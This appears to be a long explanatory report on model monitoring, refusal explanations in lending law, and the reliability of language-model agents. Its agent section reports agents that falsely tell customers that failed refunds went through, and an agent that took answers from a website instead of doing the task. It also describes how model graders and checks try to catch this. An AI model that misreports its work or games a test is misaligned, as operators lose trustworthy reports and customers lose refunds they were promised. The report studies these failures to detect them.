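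A drift alarm would probably not have revealed the problem, because the model was weak at that hospital from the start. Finding it required comparing the model's scores with patient outcomes. Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published figures ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

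Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each one's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
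|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. But most alerts were still false. At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the test had sepsis and the model flagged 17% of the others, which gives the 13% in the table. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

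The last row matters because the model gives no usable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the test excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan, detecting 60% of the remaining cases means detecting only about 42% of all cases. A hospital also can't copy another's threshold, because a threshold of 37 would have missed many more patients at Michigan than it did at Emory.

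The model's alerts could also have affected the outcomes used to test it. A patient counted as a sepsis case only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, though sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch. It may also have slightly biased the comparison between versions, because the old version ran silently and only the new one's alerts reached clinicians. Patients whom both the model and the staff missed aren't counted as errors.

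As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The study measured predictions, not survival, which also depends on the programme a hospital builds around its alerts.

### Security analysts and missed attacks

Security analysts work through a similar stream of alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners, 14 of whom had used or designed machine-learning tools. The practitioners said that they or their customers would drop a tool with too many false alarms, but not one that missed attacks, because every tool misses some and other tools might catch them. This is understandable, but it also reflects what analysts can see, since they lose time to a false alarm immediately but may not discover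 a missed attack for months.

Most of the 18 practitioners liked the idea of explanations. Fifteen thought highlighting the important features would help, and 14 thought confidence scores would. One manager suggested manually investigating any alert with confidence below 70%. But the practitioners also wanted to know what kind of attack they faced and which machines or ports to block. A feature attribution may help an analyst decide whether an alert is correct, but it provides little of that information. One engineer feared that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

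These were opinions about examples the interviewers described. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports a controlled study of security practitioners, in which the style of explanation significantly affected their mental workload and the accuracy of their decisions.

Language models can now do some of the work of investigating alerts. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent reviewed 794 alerts, missed 14 of the 475 real ones and escalated 85 of the 319 false ones. About 84% of the alerts it escalated were real, but 60% of all the alerts in the test were real. If only 2% had been real, then at the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 7% of the escalated alerts would have been real. The agent would still save work by clearing nearly three-quarters of the false alerts.

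Real alert streams are also very repetitive. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) used 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled during their work. The test set contained only 503 distinct patterns, so they mainly ranked groups of similar alerts. Handling alerts in groups could save analysts a lot of time, but one wrong decision could then dismiss the same attack many times.

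Practitioners' worries seem to change as they delegate more. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations, all with experience of language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, and a majority rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. Their concern had shifted from false alarms to attacks that analysts would miss by relying too much on a model. The earlier practitioners could tolerate an imperfect tool partly because a person investigated before acting. That protection weakens if a language model does the investigating. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of the doubts about ability may concern outdated models, but better models could make over-reliance more tempting.

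### Monitoring a chemical process with prediction intervals

Factories have an advantage over banks and security teams because they often measure the outcome soon after making the product. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) uses data from about 1,200 batches of a chemical that the Merck Group produced over five years. A random forest predicted each batch's quality from its raw materials and conditions. The data shifted suddenly when a supplier moved production to another site, and it also drifted gradually.

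Without retraining, some errors were more than twice the width of the acceptable range. Retraining every 100 batches barely helped. Retraining every five batches helped considerably, though it is less clear by how much. In one comparison the number of out-of-range predictions fell by about 80%, but in the wider benchmark the worst errors fell by only 25% to 30% after the sudden shift and 10% to 15% under gradual drift.

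Gao and colleagues chose scheduled retraining over drift alarms because reliable thresholds are hard to set with so few batches, and because they expected an alarm to go off only after predictions had deteriorated. The second reason applies to alarms based on prediction errors, but an alarm that monitored the raw materials could have gone off as soon as the new supplies arrived, before anyone made a bad batch. The benchmark didn't include drift alarms, so it doesn't show which approach is better. With three or four batches a week, frequent retraining takes little compute.

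They also used conformal prediction to put a 90% interval around each forecast. The forecasts alone identified only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside the acceptable range, while flagging every batch whose interval crossed a limit identified over 80%. However, they don't report how many good batches this also flagged, and a system that flagged every batch would detect 100% of the bad ones. The intervals were typically about half as wide as the acceptable range. If they are centred on the forecast, any forecast in the top or bottom quarter of that range triggers a warning, so there could be many false alarms.

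The intervals were also least reliable near the limits, where the plant most needed them. Coverage exceeded 90% for ordinary batches but fell below 90% near the limits, especially the upper limit. Gao and colleagues think the most likely cause is an unmeasured factor that affects the extreme batches. If so, retraining on the same inputs wouldn't fix the problem.

They suggest monitoring coverage by tracking the share of recent batches that fell inside their intervals and raising an alarm when it drops below 90%. Unlike the PSI, this responds to concept drift, and it has a natural target. But it is slow at this scale, since 50 batches take about 14 weeks. Even if nothing is wrong, coverage over 50 batches will often fall anywhere between 82% and 98%. An alarm at 90% would therefore often go off falsely, and a lower threshold could take months to detect a real decline.

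All of these results come from replaying past production. In live use, the plant would also choose raw materials using the model's forecasts. It would then rarely make batches that were forecast to fail, so it would rarely find out when those forecasts were wrong.

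## Reasons owed to applicants, customers and auditors

A lender rarely finds out which of its refusals were mistakes, because an applicant it turns away never gets the chance to repay. The applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake, for example if a missed payment on the credit report belongs to someone with the same name. But the applicant first has to know that a missed payment counted against them.

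Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, governs how American lenders explain refusals to applicants. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Explaining decisions to comply with the law is routine work for a lender, although only three of the 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named compliance as a goal of their explanations.

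### From a score to a reason

A lender can turn a model's score into reasons in four steps:

1. Choose a reference group, such as all applicants or those who only just qualified.
2. For each input, work out how far it moved this applicant's score above or below the group's average.
3. Add together the inputs that share a reason code, which is a short standard phrase such as "length of credit history".
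4. Rank the codes by how many points they cost the applicant, and print the top few on the notice.

The official commentary on the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It accepts both of the reference groups in step 1, but they can produce different top reasons. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. An applicant needs 200 points and has 180:

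| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 35 | 55 | −20 | 60 | −25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 38 | −8 | 65 | −35 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 47 | −2 | 50 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 70 | 62 | +8 | 68 | +2 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | −22 | 243 | −63 |

The applicant's main problem is high card balances when compared with people who barely qualified, but a short credit history when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are correct. Many people who barely qualified also have short histories, so a short history does little to distinguish the applicant from them.

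The first comparison is probably more helpful to someone who wants to qualify next time, since an applicant can pay down a card this year but can't build a long credit history that quickly. In this example, a notice with two reasons would include both anyway. But with 60 inputs and room for only four reasons, the choice of reference group could determine whether a reason appears.

In a scorecard, step 2 is just subtraction. A random forest has no separate points for each factor, so a lender might use Shapley values instead, with the reference group as the background sample. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two comparisons. It is not obvious how a lender would show that similarity for a model that has no points to compare.

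The reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, so the way the lender fills in missing inputs also matters. In the earlier pump example, conditional filling gave a large attribution to a temperature reading that the model ignored. With the same method, a refusal notice could list a factor that the lender's model never used, an error that independent filling avoids.

Step 3 has to come before step 4. Suppose three inputs all measure card balances and each lowers the applicant's score by 7 points, while recent applications lower it by 12. A lender that ranked the inputs separately would put recent applications first, even though card balances lowered the score by 21 points in total.

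A lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as with the commentary's example, "age of automobile". Some organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews had experts vet explanations, but a lender would break the rule if its experts removed a principal reason. If a reason is too embarrassing to print, the lender should consider removing that input from the model.

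The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without stating how long would have been acceptable. An accurate notice can therefore still leave the applicant with little idea of what to do.

### The smallest change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation is more specific, because it gives the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. One common way to write the problem is

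$$\min_{x'\in A(x)}\ \sum_j\frac{|x'_j-x_j|}{s_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge t$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $x'$ is an altered version, $f$ is the score and $t$ is the pass mark. Dividing by $s_j$, the typical spread of input $j$, allows changes in different units to be added. $A(x)$ is the set of changes the lender allows the software to consider.

Suppose the applicant is using 80% of their card limits and has a three-year credit history. Each 10-point cut in card use adds 5 points to the score, and each extra year of history adds 4. The applicant could get the missing 20 points by cutting card use to 40% or by waiting five years. If card use typically varies by 20 percentage points and history by 10 years, the sizes of the two changes relative to this variation are 40/20 = 2 and 5/10 = 0.5. The software would therefore recommend the smaller change, waiting five years,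 though most applicants would presumably rather pay down their cards.

A usable counterfactual needs limits on what can change. The lender has to hold inputs such as age constant and let others, such as the length of a credit history, change in only one direction. Changing one input can also change another. For example, an applicant who pays off credit cards with a new loan adds a recent application, which lowers the score.

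The altered applicant should also be someone who could plausibly exist. Bhatt and colleagues report that such cases are hard to find, and that many methods make crude approximations or return the nearest training case with the opposite outcome. A training case describes a real person, but it may differ from the applicant in many ways, and showing it could reveal another customer's data.

American law allows lenders to consider age in certain credit-scoring systems, so without these limits the nearest approval might be for the same applicant five years younger. That is useless as advice, even if it is true of the model, but it might help someone who wants to complain because it shows that a different age alone would have changed the decision.

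Even a practical suggestion applies only to the model as it was on the day of the decision. If the lender raises the pass mark to 210 while the applicant is paying down the card, it will refuse them again. A lender could promise to honour its suggestions for six months, but it would have to be confident that people who follow them are more likely to repay. Someone who moves a card debt to a relative's account may improve their score without becoming more likely to repay.

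These problems may help explain why counterfactuals were rare in practice. Only one of the eight deployed uses that Bhatt and colleagues describe was a counterfactual. It concerned access to Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, and was intended for engineers. The organisation judged the explanations by the size of the change, which would favour the five-year wait.

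A counterfactual explanation cannot replace the notice an American lender must send when it refuses credit. The smallest change that would have led to approval might involve only card balances, but if a short credit history was also a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to disclose it.

### American lending rules since 2025

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on complex models on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In the first, the bureau warned that a lender may be violating the law if its model is too complex for the lender to state why it refused someone, according to a summary by JD Supra (2022). In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless they accurately described the decision.

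The rule still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Neither has an exception for complex models. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), by the American law firm Venable, adds that courts, plaintiffs and other regulators may have adopted positions from the withdrawn guidance. A lender that can't explain its model therefore still has a legal problem, even if the bureau is less likely to raise it.

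The CFPB also amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups. The other two concern discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, and none of the three concerns refusal notices.

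A post-hoc explanation can meet the notice duty, but only if it is faithful. General documentation can't meet it, because each notice concerns one applicant. A validator could test the reasons by taking 1,000 refused applicants, setting the factors on each notice to the reference group's average and rerunning the model. In the example, raising the card-balance points from 35 to 55 brings the total to 200 and the applicant qualifies. The validator would do the same with factors the notices left out. If changing those often raised the score by more, the notices would be giving the wrong reasons.

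An attribution also can't explain a person's judgement. If a score is borderline and an employee then refuses the loan, the commentary requires reasons from both the scoring system and the employee's assessment, so the employee has to record their reasons. Lenders that buy credit scores must also explain their own decisions, and passing on the main factors behind the score doesn't satisfy that duty.

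### What bank validators need

The financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed hoped explanations would help them meet the 2011 model risk guidance. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. They expect the new version to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also rescinded a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

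Testing and documentation meet most of what the new guidance recommends. A validator needs to know whether borrowers the model rated as safe repaid their loans, which a SHAP chart does not show. Attributions can help with the smaller task of finding inputs to examine more closely. They may be most useful for models from outside suppliers. The guidance recognises that a bank may not receive the code or training data for these models, and SHAP can work without either if the bank can run the model on inputs of its choice.

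The guidance leaves out language models, and banks are still waiting for guidance that covers them. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, found that existing rules on model risk often don't mention explainability but imply it through their requirements for documentation, validation and review. It also warned that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggested that supervisors might accept a complex model that performs better but is harder to explain, provided the bank has adequate safeguards, with tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold.

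### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Cobalt (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses for which the duties now start on 2 December 2027.

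| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date for credit scoring | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Enable deployers to interpret the output, and give them instructions that cover accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 | Mainly documentation and test results |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | 2 December 2027 | Tests with the people who will oversee it |
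| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and inform the people affected | 2 December 2027 | Training, monitoring and records |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain an individual decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute | Reasons for the case and an account of the procedure |

Post-hoc explanations could help meet Articles 13 and 14, but neither requires a particular method. Article 14 also covers over-reliance, and showing an explanation is weak evidence that a provider has dealt with it. In the hospital trial with a deliberately biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps still did much worse than they had without AI. A provider would have stronger evidence if it gave overseers some wrong outputs and counted how many they caught.

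Article 86 is closest to the American notice. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the deployer must explain clearly what part the AI played and what the decision mainly rested on. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An attribution could help show which factors mattered most, but the lender also has to describe its procedure, because an attribution can't show whether an employee reviewed the score or had the authority to overrule it.

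It isn't clear that anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Article 86 was not postponed with other parts of the Act, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in service by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore argue that an applicant it refuses today has no such right, and that applicants assessed with its current model may never have one.

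Applicants may get more from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may add little to it in practice. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation, but suggested it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. Counterfactuals therefore have a clearer legal use in Europe than in the United States.

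In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations under Article 86 that let people challenge decisions effectively. This requires more than accuracy. Someone mistaken for a defaulter with the same name needs to see the wrong record, and an explanation that cites only "missed payments" may not identify it.

Shoppers have less protection than borrowers. If a merchant's fraud model rejects an order, Regulation B doesn't normally apply because the merchant hasn't refused credit. Article 86 is unlikely to apply either, because the Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

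### Models that need no separate explanation

A lender could avoid much of this difficulty by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and one of Moshkovitz's co-authors, made the best-known case for this in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argued that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation is right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% may get false reasons. A scorecard avoids this problem because the points it lists are the ones added up to produce the score.

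Rudin argued that readable models often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of well-chosen, meaningful inputs, as they do in much of lending. She was replying to the usual objection that such models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula.

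Rich Caruana and colleagues found similar evidence in medicine in 2015, when they compared models that predicted deaths from pneumonia. A generalised additive model, with curves for single inputs and some pairs of inputs, had an AUC of 0.86, while a random forest and boosted trees each had about 0.85. In the readable model, the team could also see that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because hospitals had been giving patients with asthma more intensive care. This pattern was dangerous, and the team could edit it out of the model.

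These examples don't show that a readable model will always be as good. A large lender might also care about differences too small to matter in a research paper. If it makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default, reducing the default rate from 4.0% to 3.9% saves $600,000. But the lender can measure that difference by building both models. Rudin proposed that organisations should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or should at least have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The reporting requirement seems hard to object to, since a careful validator would want that comparison anyway.

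A readable model doesn't remove every problem with explanations. The scorecard above is completely transparent, yet its top reason depended on the reference group. People can also read a transparent model carelessly. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists using a generalised additive model overlooked faults planted in the data.

Rudin's case is hardest to apply to language models because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to build a readable one. A lender could still use a language model only to extract income and rent from bank statements, and then use a scorecard to decide. The reasons on the notice would accurately describe the scorecard's calculation, but the income figure might be wrong. The lender would have to check a sample of extracted figures against the statements, and it could print the income figure on the notice so that the applicant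 can correct it.

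## Running language-model agents in production

An agent is harder to check than a language model that only copies an income figure from a bank statement. The agent carries out a task over several steps, calling tools such as a customer database or a refund system, and each step depends on what the earlier ones returned. A mistake in step two may therefore go unnoticed until step nine, or until a customer complains about a missing refund.

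### How teams ran agents in 2025

Much of what researchers know about deployed agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot.

Most of these teams kept their agents under tight control. In the survey, 68% of agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in live software but can't change anything, so it writes a bug report for an engineer. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which they could access only through the supplier.

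Only 29 people ranked their challenges. The category containing reliability was the most common first choice, picked by 11 of them (38%), while one (3%) picked the category containing explainability. The other 28 may still have had a use for explanations, because an engineer who wants to make an agent reliable has to find out why it fails.

Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of teams used human evaluation, based on 31 answers. They report this as the share that depend mainly on it, but the question allowed several choices, so the figure doesn't show how many relied on it most. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and instead used expert feedback, user feedback and comparisons between versions in live use. Some had little choice, such as the insurance team, which learned of errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals.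 By contrast, a team with a coding agent can check the agent's work by running the code.

These figures are a year old and describe agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which suppliers have since replaced several times. The ten-step limit is probably the most dated, since teams chose it to suit those models' abilities. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and from events about agents. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

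### Finding out why a run failed

To investigate a failure, an engineer starts with the trace, the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls and outputs. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, describe a typical case. They had models act as support agents for a simulated shop that sells computer parts. A customer asked about two graphics cards made by Vortex Labs, and three of the models replied that the shop didn't carry them, although it did. An engineer could investigate this in four steps:

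1. Read the trace back from the wrong answer to the first step that went wrong. Here the agent searched for the brand "Vortex Labs" and found nothing, because the database spells it "VortexLabs".
2. Replay that step. This means restoring everything the agent had seen up to that point and running the model again, several times. The engineer supplies the stored tool responses, so that the replay can't issue a real refund, for example.
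3. Change one thing. The engineer could add a line to the prompt that tells the agent to try a looser search when it finds nothing, or could make the search tool ignore spaces.
4. Rerun the stored test cases, which are past requests with known answers, to check that the change hasn't broken something else.

Changing the tool is the safer repair for this fault because it works with any model the shop uses. Changing the prompt might also help with misspellings, but only if the model follows it. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried a looser search without being told to.) Step 4 also matters when a supplier replaces its model. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because new ones broke their prompts.

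One successful rerun after a change is weak evidence that the change fixed the problem, because a model's output varies between runs. If the agent failed on 20% of attempts before the change and the change did nothing, it would still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The engineer needs 14 successes in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

Traces help engineers work out whether a fault lies in the model at all, which Hong and colleagues' interviewees found difficult with older models. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that its test agent failed every task involving a spreadsheet because of a missing software import. Studying the model would not have revealed this. It also reports false successes, in which the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. An engineer who reads only the failed traces would miss these.

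*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 56 agent failures by cause. The agents had to reproduce the results of published research from its code. In 18 cases the agent computed the wrong thing, and in 14 it ran out of time after repeated failed repairs. Fourteen of the 18 wrong computations came from a single scaffold, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. With the same model, GPT-5.4 at medium effort, one scaffold succeeded on 94.9% of tasks and another on 51.3%. A team with an unreliable agent should therefore check its scaffold before paying for a better model.

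### Grading by another model

People can't read thousands of traces a day, so 52% of the teams that answered Pan and colleagues' question had another language model grade the agent's work. The grader receives the trace and a list of criteria and returns a verdict, often with a confidence score. It can grade every run instead of a sample and check things a simple rule can't, such as whether a reply answered the customer's question.

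All the interviewed teams that used a model as a grader also used human reviewers. Two of them sent experts the low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, nobody would see the high-confidence verdicts that are wrong.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim success after failing a task, for example by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. A business would particularly want a grader to catch this error. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents from eight model families failed 1,730 times, and they claimed success in 36% of those failures.

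Advani asked five language models to separate these false successes from real ones, using five prompts. The best AUC was 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. Giving the graders the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, didn't raise it. The graders tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work, and the best result came when Advani hid the agent's final message. In a second set of tasks, where agents left no closing message, the best grader scored 0.54.

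A simple classifier based on word patterns reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani also reports that if a team reviews the 10% of conversations that look most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes, while the best grader finds 13%. That comparison is unfair to the grader because the recall and precision figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of its test cases but only about 7% of the classifier's. When half the cases are false successes, reviewing 10% of the cases can find at most about a fifth of them, however good the grader is. The classifier still looks better on AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix of cases, but its advantage is smaller than the 72% and 13% figures suggest.

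The classifier's AUC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so each business would need its own labelled examples. The graders were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

For refunds, a team can check the outcome more directly by looking in the refund system. How confident the agent sounded doesn't affect a database query. Advani recommends such checks where the stakes are high. They work only when success leaves a record, though, so a team whose agent gives advice will still need a person or a model to judge the advice.

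Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, give the grading model a smaller role. It only labels evidence, by a majority of three votes, and fixed rules turn the labels into a verdict. Their system takes a run that a benchmark has already marked as a pass and checks four things:

- whether the benchmark's own grading code gives the same result again;
- whether the agent obtained its answer through work that appears in the trace;
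- whether its closing claim was true;
- whether it gets the same result in five runs.

They applied the four checks to 180 passes by five agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and only 76 (42%) survived all four. Of the other 104, 90 failed a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, so a team could find most of the doubtful passes by rerunning the grading code and repeating the task. The 42% reflects a strict standard, because an agent that succeeds four times out of five fails the last check.

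### Four dimensions of reliability

A success rate from a single run can't show whether an agent would succeed again tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the tester does | What scores well |
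|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs each task five times | The same outcome, similar steps and similar cost |
| Robustness | Rewords the request, renames data fields or makes tools fail | Accuracy close to normal |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is after each task | Confidence that matches the success rate and is higher for successes |
| Safety | Has a language model check the trace against a list of rules | Few violations, and only minor ones |

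The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a rare disaster would be easy to miss in a good average.

The most important part of consistency is whether the outcome stays the same. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

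$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}=(2p-1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all $T$ tasks:

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it does each half the time.

Suppose that one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest:

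| | 90% on every task | Always right on 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 90% |

The second agent is easier to manage. Once the team knows which tasks the agent fails on, it can send those to a person. But the first agent may be more useful if the team can check each result cheaply, because a second attempt after every failure would raise its success rate to 99%. Retrying the second agent would waste money because it would fail on the same tasks again.

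An agent that always fails also scores well on consistency alone. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this by defining reliability as success in every repeated run, the measure in the last row of the table. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time, since none can replace the others.

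With only five runs, the formula also overstates consistency somewhat. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2. The first agent in the table would average 0.71 instead of 0.64. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. Outcome-consistency scores from early drafts of the paper aren't comparable with later ones either, because those drafts used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results.

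### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

They conclude that reliability has improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy has climbed steadily. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. According to Princeton University's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a success rate of 62.8% and consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other, so how dependable a model appears can vary with the task.

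Results varied by metric. Most models coped well with failing tools and renamed fields, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. The models tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Calibration had improved, especially in Anthropic's models.

Agents' confidence hadn't improved in the same way at separating successes from failures. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded on 80% of tasks, but its confidence separated successes from failures with an AUC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. A team couldn't use that confidence to decide which runs a person should review.

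The headline claim of a lag is weaker than these findings. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so the more accurate agents were nearly always the more reliable ones. Reliability appears to lag because it ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. But robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and even the three least accurate agents scored at least 0.92 on it, so that third had too little room to rise as fast as accuracy did.

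Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent with an average success rate of $a$ can't score below $(2a-1)^2$, so one that succeeds 93% of the time must score at least 0.74. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 17%, scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently. The lower bound gives some support to an objection that Rabanser and colleagues discuss, that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Their reply is fair for GAIA, but less so for tasks that agents have nearly mastered.

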